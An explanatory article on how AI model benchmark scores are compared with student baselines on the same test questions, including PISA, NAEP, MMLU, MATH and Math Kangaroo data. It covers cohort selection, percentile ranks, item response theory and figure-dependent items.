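# Comparing AI Models with Students on the Same Test Questions: Human Baselines and Their Validity

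## What a student baseline is and where the numbers come from

Developers of AI models track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which they score each new model. Many benchmarks reuse questions originally written for school or university students, so human results often exist for the same questions. A student baseline is the result that a stated group of students got on the items (individually scored test questions) that a model also answers. It serves as the point of comparison for the model. The models are mostly large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and reply in text. Some also accept pictures.

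In one item from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, students must find the average speed of Helen, who cycles 4 km to a river in 9 minutes and 3 km home in 6 minutes. She covers 7 km in 15 minutes, so the answer is 28 km/h. A student who averages the speeds of the two legs gets about 28.3, which is wrong. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model this item and 19 other PISA items, five times each. All 100 answers were right. The 15-year-olds who were given these items in PISA solved 41% of them on average.

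The two percentages come from the same items, scored by roughly the same standard, but they measure different things. The 41% is an average over a great many teenagers, a few of whom may have been able to solve all 20 items and a few none. The 100% comes from five runs of one program, so it shows how consistent that program is, not how much individuals vary. Because these PISA items had been public for years, they or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Strohmaier and colleagues therefore wrote 20 parallel problems with the same mathematics in new settings. o3 solved those too, so memory of the exact wording is unlikely to explain its score.

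### The basic quantities

Suppose five students take a four-question test, and a model then answers the same questions. In this invented table, 1 means a correct answer and 0 means a wrong one.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Emil | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
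| Proportion correct | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | mean 50% |
| Discrimination | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Model | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The five students are the cohort, the group whose results make up the baseline. The proportion correct is the share of them who answer an item correctly. Some papers call it the "difficulty index", which is confusing because a higher value means an easier item. *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses that name and divides by the number of attempts instead of the number of students, which can change the result. If Ben and Emil had left item 4 blank, Dev's one correct answer would make the proportion one in five by students and one in three by attempts.

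Discrimination measures how well an item separates strong students from weak ones. Cherian and colleagues use one of several formulas, subtracting the proportion correct among the bottom-scoring fifth of the cohort from the proportion correct among the top-scoring fifth, which gives a number between −1 and 1. In the table each fifth is a single student, so the calculation is Ana's result minus Emil's. Item 1, the easiest on the paper, has a discrimination of zero because both of them solved it. Item 4, the hardest, also has a discrimination of zero because neither did.

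The model got three of the four items right, or 75%, against a cohort mean of 50%. Its percentile rank, the percentage of the cohort that its score beats, is 80%, because it beats everyone except Ana, with whom it ties. This rank depends on the cohort. If five classmates with full marks were added, the model's rank would fall to 40%, though its score would still be 75%. The model and Ana have the same total but missed different items. The model missed an item that most of the cohort solved, and it solved the item that Dev was the only student to solve.

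A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, and validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of the score. An arithmetic item from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of school achievement, shows how the construct differs from the score. Students had to work out how many army buses were needed to transport 1,128 soldiers if each bus held 36. As *Is it time for a science counterpart of the Benezet-Berman mathematics teaching* recounts, 70% of a sample of 45,000 students did the long division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer, 32. Another 29% answered "31 remainder 12". So 70% of students showed the ability if the construct is long division, but only 23% did if it is applying arithmetic to a real situation. A benchmark table that listed only "23% correct" would not show which of the two abilities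 the other students lacked.

Test makers validate a test by trying candidate items on a sample of students, dropping those that don't separate stronger students from weaker ones, and checking whether scores on the finished test agree with other measures of the same ability. In *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, Roschelle, a learning scientist, objects that all this evidence comes from humans. A law exam may predict who will make a good law student because people who have the knowledge it tests also tend to have other abilities it doesn't test. A language model may have the knowledge without those other abilities. Roschelle offers no data on models here, and the argument shows only that the evidence from humans isn't guaranteed to apply to them. A test built for students could still rank models sensibly, but researchers would have to check this using results from models.

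### The one-parameter formula

Proportions correct depend on who sat the test. Give the four invented items to a stronger class and every proportion will rise, although the items are the same. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that pulls these two influences apart: each test taker gets an ability, each item gets a difficulty, and the model predicts the chance of a correct answer from both. The simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, reads

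P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a student with ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, the exponential is exp(−1), about 0.37, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore a convention.

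Software fits the model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. When everyone has answered the same items, students with equal totals get equal ability estimates. Ben, Carla and Dev therefore get the same estimate, even though Dev missed the easiest item and solved the hardest. A perfect score has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes it more probable. o3's perfect score on the PISA items is an extreme case of the ceiling effect, in which nearly all answers are correct and scores no longer show which student or model is better.

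Fitting the formula requires each person's answer to each item. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Take Out Your Calculators* that these records are often proprietary or available only as totals. They had only the published percentages for their NAEP items, so they prompted language models to play students of different levels and fitted the formula to the models' answers.

### Where a human number can come from

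Contest organisers tend to hold the richest records. The organiser of a multiple-choice contest can keep every entrant's chosen option on every item, and an analyst can compute all the quantities above from such a file. The largest comparisons of models with schoolchildren use such files from the Math Kangaroo contest. Cherian and colleagues obtained theirs from the contest's US organiser, and Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) obtained theirs for *M3Kang* from the Catalan Mathematical Society. The main drawback is that researchers need permission from the organiser, who decides which years and details to release. Researchers also have no say in who entered.

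Published examination statistics are easier to get but less detailed. Acquaye and colleagues took 631 multiple-choice mathematics items for grades 4, 8 and 12 from NAEP's public website, each with the percentage of students nationwide who answered correctly and a breakdown by demographic group. These percentages allow a model to be compared with students on each item, but they can't be used to calculate its percentile rank because they don't show how many students reached a given total score. Other examinations publish only the distribution of total scores, so outsiders can compute a percentile rank but can't compare results on single items.

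Such statistics cost the benchmark's makers almost nothing because testing programmes have already paid to produce them. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) put the average cost of creating and reviewing a NAEP item at $3,700. It found few published figures for other testing programmes, but the panel's experience suggested that a simple item costs hundreds of dollars, including pilot testing.

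Testing organisations have already estimated the difficulty of some items from large samples. For example, a released PISA item about the length of a man's stride has a proportion correct of 34% across OECD countries and a difficulty of 611 points on the PISA mathematics scale. Researchers can use such calibrated items to place a new test taker on an existing scale without recruiting any students. Calibrating new items, however, requires pilot studies, for which Acquaye and colleagues cite weeks of work and costs that reach thousands of dollars.

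When the items are new, no past cohort has answered them, so the benchmark's makers have to recruit people themselves. They can record every answer, fix the time limit and ask participants how they worked, but skilled people are expensive and the group is usually small and local. The research group Epoch AI ran a competition to get a human score for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, most teams were about half undergraduates and half subject experts, and the participants came largely from the Boston mathematics community, which has few specialists in analysis. A competition held in another city might well have produced a different score.

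The remaining source is paid online workers, recruited through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers can collect answers from many of them quickly, without the agreement of a school or examination board. Item-level answers exist in principle, but readers usually see only a single mean. The workers behind that mean may never have studied the subject, and the small payment gives them little reason to struggle with a hard item.

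### Two early baselines

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. It reports two human baselines, one from online workers and one from examination statistics. The online workers, who were unspecialised and recruited through Mechanical Turk, got 34.5% right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. The workers' score is about what one would expect from people who knew the answer to one question in eight and guessed at the rest.

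The other figure, 89.8%, is an estimate of expert performance, but no group of experts sat the test. Where a subject drew on a real examination, the paper used the score of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Where no such statistic existed, it used what it called an educated guess. The estimate therefore combines top candidates from many separate examinations, and nobody is a 95th-percentile candidate in medicine, law and physics at once. Using the median candidate instead would have given a lower figure. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, above the online workers and far below the composite expert. The gap between those two baselines was too wide for this result to show much about how the model compared with any actual student.

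In March 2021, much the same group released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). They drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, one who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A student who had a perfect score on the AMC 10, a national contest, and had competed several times in the US olympiad got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

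The paper fairly described these results as "rough but informative". They show that the problems are hard for educated adults. But with only 20 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 70% to 97% for the medallist, who scored 90%, and from about 22% to 61% for the student who disliked mathematics, who scored 40%. The medallist's errors were all small arithmetic slips, so the missing 10% has more to do with calculating by hand at three minutes a problem than with problem solving, which the dataset was built to measure. The paper put expert performance at 100% given enough time.

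This hardly mattered in 2021, when the best model in the paper scored 6.9%, far below any human score, but it matters once models reach the human range. By August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, public models were solving more than 95% of competition problems up to level 5 on a difficulty scale compiled by Epoch AI, and models have improved a great deal since. A sample of six people and 20 problems is too small to show whether a model that scores in the nineties is better or worse than an olympiad medallist.

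### Why large student cohorts looked like an improvement

Cherian and colleagues complained that where earlier benchmarks gave human results at all, the results came from few people with little variety of background and left much room for speculation. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that take images and found a human baseline in only 49. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) tells researchers to specify which human population serves as the reference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them.

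A large student cohort addresses several of these complaints. If half of a population can solve an item, the proportion correct has a standard error of about 20 percentage points in a sample of six people, but only half a point in a sample of 10,000. With that precision, an analyst can compare single items and look for questions on which students and a model perform differently. A full distribution of scores lets the analyst report a percentile rank instead of a vague "human level", and results by school grade show whether a model scores closer to ten-year-olds or to seventeen-year-olds. The students also took the test as a real contest or examination, so they had their own reasons to try, and the organisers did not write it to make a model look weak or strong.

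A large cohort can still be unrepresentative, however. Children who enter a mathematics contest are probably keener on mathematics than their classmates, and a hundred thousand entrants would represent all children no better than a hundred would. A percentile rank based on such a cohort therefore compares a model only with children who enter the contest.

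## Contest records: models against Math Kangaroo entrants

Math Kangaroo is a yearly multiple-choice mathematics contest for schoolchildren. It began in France in 1991 to interest young people in mathematics, and by 2025 it had spread to 111 countries, according to Toronto Metropolitan University (2025), one of its Canadian hosts. More than six million students take part each year. Two studies have compared language models with tens of thousands of these students, one using records from the United States and the other from Catalonia. OpenAI's GPT-4o appears in both and ranks far higher among the Catalan students than among the American ones. Together, the studies give some idea of how much a student baseline depends on which students are in it.

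### The papers and the points

In the United States each paper serves two neighbouring grades, so there are six papers a year, from grades 1 and 2 up to grades 11 and 12. The papers for grades 1 to 4 have 24 items and the others have 30. Every item has five options, one of them correct, and students get 75 minutes. A correct answer earns 3, 4 or 5 points, with more points for items that the organisers expect students to find harder. The maximum is 96 points on a short paper and 120 on a long one. The American contest doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. None of the papers requires calculus.

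Many items depend on a picture. In one from the 2020 paper for grades 1 and 2, a kangaroo goes up a staircase 3 steps at a time while a rabbit comes down 2 steps at a time, and students must find the step where the animals meet. Only the picture shows where they start. The correct answer is 6, which fits a kangaroo starting at the foot of the stairs and a rabbit starting on step 10, since both reach step 6 after two moves. GPT-4o placed the kangaroo on step 1, found that the two positions never matched, and chose 7. Google's Gemini-Pro calculated the least common multiple of 3 and 2, which is irrelevant to the problem, and chose 6. It received credit because the scoring is based only on the chosen option.

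The contest also differs from country to country. National organisers select the problems together, but each country translates and adapts them and sorts them into grade groups that suit its schools (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). The Catalan contest data cover eight levels for students aged 10 to 18, and the Catalan rules deduct marks for wrong answers.

### SMART-840: American entrants from 2020 to 2024

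Cherian and colleagues built a dataset called SMART-840 from the American papers of 2020 to 2024. They used every item to avoid any suspicion that they had picked questions models find hard. The six papers each year contain 168 items in total, or 840 over five years. Joanna Matthiesen, a co-author, is chief executive of Math Kangaroo USA, which supplied the student records. These cover nearly 30,000 entrants a year, most in grades 1 to 8. Each of grades 9 to 12 has fewer than 1,000, perhaps because older students have other contests to enter.

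The researchers gave each model the question's text and picture, and asked it to explain its steps and finish with one of the five options. They ran the main models at least twice on every item. They counted an item as wrong if the model refused to answer or if their program could not find an option in the reply. They also checked all of GPT-4o's replies by hand to see whether the automatic scoring had caused its errors, and GPT-4o's mean score hardly changed.

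The students got 64.2% of items right on average, GPT-4o 42.4%, Claude-3 Opus 38.3% and Gemini-Pro 31.7%. Blind guessing would give about 20%. The student average weights all twelve grades equally, so the small twelfth grade counts as much as the much larger third grade. The equal weighting matters little because the grade averages all lie between 58.8% and 70.1%.

The results table wrongly gives Claude-3 Sonnet a mean of 49.7%. The six scores in its row average about 46.6%. The printed mean is identical to the model's score on the paper for grades 11 and 12, so someone probably copied the wrong cell. With the corrected mean, Claude-3 Sonnet still scores higher than GPT-4o, but it trails the students by nearly 18 percentage points instead of 15.

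All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now only of historical interest. The scores also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the grades 1 and 2 test with the same items, GPT-4o's score had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Cherian and colleagues also worked out where each model would have placed in the 2024 contest by adding up the points for its correct answers and looking up the national rank and percentile for that total. GPT-4o's rank among first graders was 49, but more than 48 children beat it, because students with equal scores share a rank and many scores are equal. In the 2026 contest, 7,680 students placed in the national "Top 20", according to Math Kangaroo USA. GPT-4o's percentile rank among first graders was 57, so about four in ten of those children did at least as well as the model.

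That percentile looks high beside the averages. Over the five years, GPT-4o got 41.6% right on the test for grades 1 and 2, while first graders got 58.8%. A good result in 2024 may explain some of the mismatch. Another likely reason is that the students' average counts only the items they attempted, whereas a skipped item earns no points in the contest. The 22-point gap between the overall means may therefore overstate how far GPT-4o was behind.

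The other models' ranks vary even more from test to test. Claude-3 Sonnet beat 73% of ninth graders but only 8% of sixth graders. Each rank comes from a single test of 24 or 30 questions, so a few lucky or unlucky answers can change it a lot.

### M3Kang: Catalan entrants in 2024

The M3Kang dataset, which Torres-Camps and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research published in January 2026, is about twice as large. It contains 1,747 items from the Catalan papers of 2007 to 2024. The researchers left out problems with Catalan terms in the figures or answer options, removed duplicates, and translated the rest into English and then into many other languages. People checked every English item against the original and discarded 42 mistranslations.

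For the comparison with humans they had item-level results from more than 68,000 students who entered the 2024 contest, on 114 of the items. They tested newer models than Cherian and colleagues did, and averaged three runs of each. These are the scores on all 1,747 items in English:

| Model | Items correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.4% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 67.1% |
| Kimi-Thinking-2506 | 50.5% |
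| GPT-4o | 43.7% |

On the 2024 items, Gemini-2.5-Pro beat 87% of the Catalan entrants at the lowest of the eight levels, 96% at the second and 98% at the third. At each of the five upper levels, it beat between 99.6% and 99.9%. It did not come first at any level. With more than 68,000 entrants, beating 99.9% of the students at a level still leaves a handful who did as well or better.

The percentile ranks are based on only about 14 items per level (114 items across eight levels), because the researchers filtered some items out and kept any item that appeared on several test papers only at the lowest of those levels. One more correct answer therefore raises a score by about 7 percentage points. At the lowest level, GPT-4o's percentile rank was 37 in English but 44 in a group of four languages (Indonesian, Lithuanian, Catalan and Estonian). This gap is more plausibly due to a difference of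 about one answer than to better reasoning in those languages.

### The same model against two cohorts

GPT-4o's percentile rank among all American entrants in 2024 ranged from 13 in grade 4 to 57 in grade 1. Among Catalan entrants that year, it ranged from 37 to 94. Part of the difference comes from the age ranges, since the Catalan records start at age 10. Their eight levels cover ages 10 to 18, about one school year each, so they can be roughly compared with grades 5 to 12.

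| US grade | GPT-4o's percentile rank, US entrants | Catalan level | GPT-4o's percentile rank, Catalan entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 0 | 37 |
| 6 | 29 | 1 | 47 |
| 7 | 46 | 2 | 62 |
| 8 | 40 | 3 | 94 |
| 9 | 24 | 4 | 89 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 89 |
| 11 | 21 | 6 | 77 |
| 12 | 29 | 7 | 62 |

At the youngest age, GPT-4o ranks slightly higher against American entrants than against Catalan ones. At all other ages it ranks higher against the Catalans, by about 70 percentile points around grades 9 and 10. GPT-4o would therefore look like a weak contestant for its grade from the American ranks alone, but a strong one from the Catalan ranks.

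A model's percentile rank can depend heavily on which students it is compared with. American first and second graders take the same paper, so GPT-4o's one score can be compared with both grades. GPT-4o scored higher than 57% of the first graders and 30% of the second graders. The questions, the rules and the model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the 27-point drop in percentile rank came from the second graders' extra year of age and schooling. The comparison between the two countries is harder to interpret because several things differ at once.

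Improvement in GPT-4o explains little of the difference between the two studies' findings. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name, and neither study reports which version it tested, but GPT-4o averaged 43.4% on the American papers for grades 5 to 12 and 43.7% on M3Kang.

The studies also scored answers differently. Cherian and colleagues ranked models by contest points, which give more weight to harder items, while Torres-Camps and colleagues counted correct answers. This makes little difference to GPT-4o, whose share of the available points on the American papers was always within 2 percentage points of its share of correct answers. Blank answers may matter more. Catalan students have a reason to leave items blank, and M3Kang counts each blank as a fifth of a correct answer. This probably understates what some students could have scored and so raises the models' ranks.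 The effect is hard to estimate without knowing how many items students left blank, but it would have to be very large to produce a gap of 70 points.

Differences between the items are a more serious rival explanation. Torres-Camps and colleagues themselves criticize an earlier Kangaroo dataset, described in *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025), for comparing languages using exam papers from different countries. They argue that this is unfair because each country selects its own problems. The same objection applies to comparing a Catalan rank with an American one. Removing duplicates may add to the problem. An upper-level paper loses the items it shares with younger students' papers, and these are probably among its easier ones, so the remaining items would be harder for students than the paper they actually took.

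Even so, the Catalan cohort seems much less selected. Microsoft's small Phi-4 model got only 28.8% of the M3Kang items right in English, not far above guessing, yet it beat 56% of the entrants at level 3 and 62% at level 4. Qwen-2.5-3B, also small, got 30.3% right and beat 63% at level 3 and 55% at level 4. Unless both models did unusually well on the 2024 items, the typical Catalan student at these levels scored only around 30%. American eighth and ninth graders got about 64% of the items they attempted right. GPT-4o scored about the same on both sets of items. This doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty for students, since items that are hard for students need not be hard for models, but it makes it less likely that the items account for the whole gap.

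Existing records could probably show whether the difference in students' scores comes from the cohort. The national organisers draw on a joint selection of problems, so some 2024 problems very likely appeared in both countries. If Catalan students did much worse than Americans of the same age on those shared problems, the cohort would be the cause. Neither study reports this comparison.

### How students come to enter

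The simplest evidence about selection is the number of entrants relative to the population. Math Kangaroo USA's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026) reports 44,070 US entrants in 2024, or roughly 13 per 100,000 people in a country of about 340 million. Catalonia, with about 8 million people, had 68,000 entrants, or roughly 850 per 100,000, even without counting children under ten. The Catalan entrants must include many students with no special interest in mathematics, while the American entrants could all be enthusiasts.

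Torres-Camps and colleagues don't describe how the Catalan students came to take part. Such a high rate would be consistent with schools entering whole classes, but we can't conclude that from the rate alone.

More is known about the contest in the United States. Entrants register individually through an account with the organiser and choose a centre. A newsletter from Math Kangaroo USA describes both in-person centres and virtual "self-proctored" ones, so some students take the contest without an outside supervisor, and a few may have had help from a parent. MB News' *Manhattan Beach Students Shine in International Math Kangaroo Competition* (2025) reports that the 2025 centres in Manhattan Beach, California, included a public middle school and a branch of the tutoring chain Mathnasium. Private centres register only their own students, according to *Math Kangaroo USA Competition and Online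 Prep Programs*, a listing on the children's activities website Enrichment.kids. A child is therefore more likely to enter if a parent, teacher or tutor has heard of the contest and thinks it worthwhile.

The organiser implies that the entry fee also keeps some children out. It describes donations from the company Think Academy as removing a barrier, because they let nearly 1,000 students from Title I schools, which serve many low-income families, enter free over two years. That is a small number compared with the 53,562 entrants in 2025 alone.

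The entrants aren't geographically representative of the country either. According to Math Kangaroo USA's *Math Kangaroo 2025 Statistics*, 26,407 entrants in 2025 came from the western states and only 3,719 from the Midwest, although the two regions have similar populations. Where children live need not affect how well they do mathematics, but the imbalance shows that the contest spreads through local networks of schools, tutors and parents.

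The rewards appeal most to children who expect to do well. Top scorers can win scholarships, cash and places at mathematics camps, and the organiser gives out some old papers free for practice. Many former entrants whom the organiser profiles were about to start at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford, but it chose them as success stories, so we can learn little from them about the average entrant. One recalls that at his first contest, in third grade, he stopped early and handed in his paper because he thought the prizes went to whoever finished fastest. He still made the national winners' list, but his story shows that a child's score on one morning can be lower than the child was able to achieve.

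Canada's cohort, like that of the United States, is small, with 6,832 entrants in 2025, or about 17 per 100,000 people. Its 56 host sites included Toronto Metropolitan University and other universities and colleges. Students who have to travel to a university to take part are probably keener, as a group, than those who can enter in their own classroom.

An invented example shows how much this selection matters. Suppose that mathematical ability follows a bell curve and that American entrants average one standard deviation above other children their age, with the same spread. A model at the 30th percentile among the entrants would then be at about the 68th percentile among all children. If the entrants averaged only half a standard deviation above, the model would be at about the 49th. Nobody has measured the real difference for the SMART-840 entrants, so a model's rank among them can't be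 converted into a rank among American children in general. Still, if entrants are better at mathematics than their classmates, as seems fairly clear, a model's rank among them understates its rank among all children.

The cohort also changes over time. Math Kangaroo USA's *2026 Math Kangaroo Statistics* lists 60,504 entrants, 37% more than in 2024. If the newcomers are less committed to mathematics than earlier entrants, the same performance will earn a higher percentile rank in 2026 than in 2024, and a model could appear to improve without answering more questions correctly.

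### Newer models on Kangaroo papers

By 2025 the best models had reached or passed the average of the human comparison groups on problems of this kind. *MATH-Vision*, a benchmark of 3,040 mathematics problems with images, lists a human score of 68.8%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 73.3% and GPT-5 72.0%. These models still missed items meant to be easy. In a test by the consultancy Addepto, described in *Can an LLM Get an IQ Score?*, Gemini-2.5-Pro got only about 61% of the three-point items for grades 5 and 6 right. The exact figure deserves little weight because it comes from a company blog post about a small set of items.

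Dekoninck and colleagues, who run the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, built a more demanding version from the 2025 contest. They used the Albanian papers, which had clearer pictures than other editions, and translated all 168 items into English. They gave models each item as a single image containing the question, picture and options, with no separate text, so models had to read everything from the image.

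MathArena has since retired this set along with its other contest benchmarks, citing contamination and saturation (the ceiling effect). It now uses problems from recent research papers. On its current set, the top score rose in one year from a little under 20% (GPT-5) to 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol).

The 2025 set has no student records, so percentile ranks can't be calculated for it. Even with such records, the choice of cohort would make little difference for a model that gets nearly every item right, because it would beat almost all the entrants in either country. The choice matters most for models that score in the middle of the range, as GPT-4o did, because many students have similar scores there and a stronger or weaker group of entrants can change a model's percentile rank by dozens of points.

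## Why model scores do not fall as grade level rises

When Cherian and colleagues tested models on the US Kangaroo papers, GPT-4o got 41.6% of the items right for grades 1 and 2 and 50.0% for grades 11 and 12. Gemini-Pro's score rose from 25.8% to 41.3%, and Claude-3 Sonnet's barely changed. Organisers make the papers harder for older students, so anyone who can score 50% on the paper for grades 11 and 12 should do far better on the one for grades 1 and 2.

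Cherian and colleagues concluded that models "lack the foundations to correctly answer problems designed for younger children". Children learn mathematics in order, so a student who can find where two curves intersect could trace a curved path years earlier. A model that solves the advanced problem but fails the simple one is probably reaching its answers in some other way. The researchers suspected that models rely on a problem's similarity to their training examples, which may include more olympiad problems than puzzles for six-year-olds. They acknowledged that the exams for older children also contain more problems without pictures, but did not correct the scores for this.

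### Correcting for the share of pictures

Figure-based items, which include a picture or diagram, make up 89% of the test papers for grades 1 and 2 but only 49% of those for grades 11 and 12. The rest are text-only items, which have just words and symbols. The models of 2024 did much worse on figure-based items than on text-only ones, so the youngest children's papers had more of the items these models were bad at. Cherian and colleagues published GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of item, so we can calculate what it would have scored if every paper had the same mix as those for grades 11 and 12.

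| Grades | Share of items with a figure | GPT-4o, figure-based | GPT-4o, text-only | GPT-4o, all items | All items, with the grade 11–12 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89% | 36.4% | 92.3% | 42.5% | 65.1% |
| 3–4 | 85% | 30.4% | 72.2% | 36.7% | 51.9% |
| 5–6 | 83% | 31.5% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 44.9% |
| 7–8 | 65% | 38.1% | 62.3% | 46.7% | 50.5% |
| 9–10 | 52% | 32.1% | 55.6% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
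| 11–12 | 49% | 32.9% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The overall scores in this table match the replies that the researchers checked by hand, which is why the first is 42.5% and not 41.6%. For grades 1 and 2, the reweighted score is

0.487 × 36.4% + 0.513 × 92.3% = 65.1%

If every paper had the same mix of items, GPT-4o would have scored 15 points higher on the youngest children's papers than on the oldest students'. It was less accurate in grades 11 and 12 than in grades 1 and 2 on both kinds of item, yet its overall score was higher in the older grades. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

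The reweighted score of 65% depends on very few items, however. Over five years, the papers for grades 1 and 2 had only 13 text-only items, and GPT-4o solved 12 of them (92.3%). Each item moves the reweighted score by about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 92.3% runs from about 67% to 99%, and at the lower end the reweighted score would be 52%. Pooling grades 1 to 4 gives 31 text-only items and a reweighted score of about 58%. From grade 3 upwards, the reweighted scores show no clear trend. The calculation therefore removes the evidence that GPT-4o did worse on younger children's papers, but it doesn't show that the model's accuracy fell steadily with grade.

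Gemini-Pro's overall score rose by 15 points only because the papers for older students had more text-only items. It scored between 19.6% and 21.8% on figure-based items in every pair of grades, about what random guessing would give. On text-only items, its score fell from 69% in grades 1 and 2 to 61% in grades 11 and 12. Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 46% to 30% on figure-based items and from 100% to 62% on text-only items, as one would expect of a test taker with fixed ability.

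The gap between models and students also changes with grade level. Cherian and colleagues reported that the models trailed younger children by 30 to 40 points and high-school students by only 10 to 20. On figure-based items, GPT-4o trailed by about 32 points at both ends of the school range (36% against 68% in the youngest pair of grades, and 33% against 65% in the oldest). On text-only items, it was 28 points ahead of students in the youngest pair and level with them in the oldest. The student percentages match the averages for the older grade in each pair, so the model would do slightly better in a comparison with first graders.

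OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, accepted only text. It solved all 31 text-only items for grades 1 to 4, so models could already do the arithmetic and logic in young children's problems when the problems were in words. One figure-based item for third graders shows four puzzle pieces that form a rectangle with a calculation on it, and asks for the result. The sum is easy once the pieces are in place, but GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro both got it wrong. GPT-4o tried to arrange the symbols 3, 2, 1 and + into an equation such as 3 + 2 = 1, and Gemini-Pro gave the calculation as 18 + 6.

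The models of 2024 lacked the "foundations" if those include seeing how shapes fit together. But they did just as badly on the figures in test papers for seventeen-year-olds, so the grade-level trend is not evidence that they were especially weak in early mathematics.

### Figures that repeat the text

Torres-Camps and colleagues found a similar rise in model scores with level in the Catalan papers, but the mix of items explains only part of it. The lower levels again have a larger share of figure-based items. The models tended to do worse on text-only items as the level rose, as one would expect. But most models did better on figure-based items at higher levels, and this trend was strongest for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best model in the study.

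The researchers examined the items and found that figure-based items at lower grade levels mostly test whether the student understands the picture. At higher levels, the text tends to describe what the picture shows, and the difficult part is the reasoning that follows. A model that reasons well can then solve the problem without using the picture.

Two Kangaroo items from *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* differ in how much they rely on a drawing. In one, students must count the routes an ant can take from point A to point B without using any segment twice, which they cannot do without the drawing. The other asks students to find angle PQR. It also has a drawing, but its text specifies that PQ, QS, SP and ST are equal, that angle STP is 42°, that QR meets RS at a right angle, and that R, S and T lie on a straight line.

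This problem can be solved from the text alone. Triangle PQS has three equal sides, so each of its angles is 60°. Triangle PST has two equal sides, so angle PST is 180° − 2 × 42° = 96°. The angles at S along the straight line add to 180°, which leaves 24° for angle QSR. Triangle QRS has a right angle at R, so angle SQR is 66°, and angle PQR is 60° + 66° = 126°. A benchmark that sorts items only by whether they have a picture would put this problem in the same category as the ant problem.

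The explanation is plausible, but Torres-Camps and colleagues support it only with their own reading of the items. They don't report how many figures at each level repeat the text, and they didn't test the models on the same items with the figures removed. If they are right, removing the figures should lower scores much less at the upper levels. The American results don't show the same pattern. GPT-4o's accuracy on figure-based items stayed between 30% and 38% in all grades, and Claude-3 Sonnet's fell. The American tests start with students about four years younger, and that study used older models, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

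*Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* offers some indirect support. It covers Kangaroo papers in four languages from 2014 to 2024. Its best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 45.4% of the items with images correctly and 75.9% of those without, while GPT-4o scored 40.2% and 65.3%. Accuracy again rose with level, which the paper links to fewer images and more abstract reasoning at higher levels, but it doesn't give figures to separate these two causes. It reports that models did well when a figure merely accompanied a complete text, and badly when they had to read a measurement from a scale or grid in the picture.

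Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, ran the missing experiment on a different set of problems. They started with 541 items from a US mathematics curriculum for grades 6 to 8, each with one picture, and kept the 376 (about 70%) in which the picture contains information that a solver can't recover from the text. Six models attempted each of these items three times with the picture and three times without it.

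With the picture, the best models scored in the mid-50s. The six models included o3, which had answered all 20 PISA word problems correctly in Strohmaier and colleagues' test. Without the picture, the models mostly declined to answer and were rarely right by luck, which suggests that the researchers had chosen items that can't be solved from the text alone. Croteau and Heffernan also examined 83 items in detail and found that misreading the picture was the main cause of failure for the models that don't reason at length. No students took the items as part of the study, so the scores can't be compared with a human baseline. They still show that models of 2025 had trouble with essential figures in middle school problems as well as in puzzles for small children.

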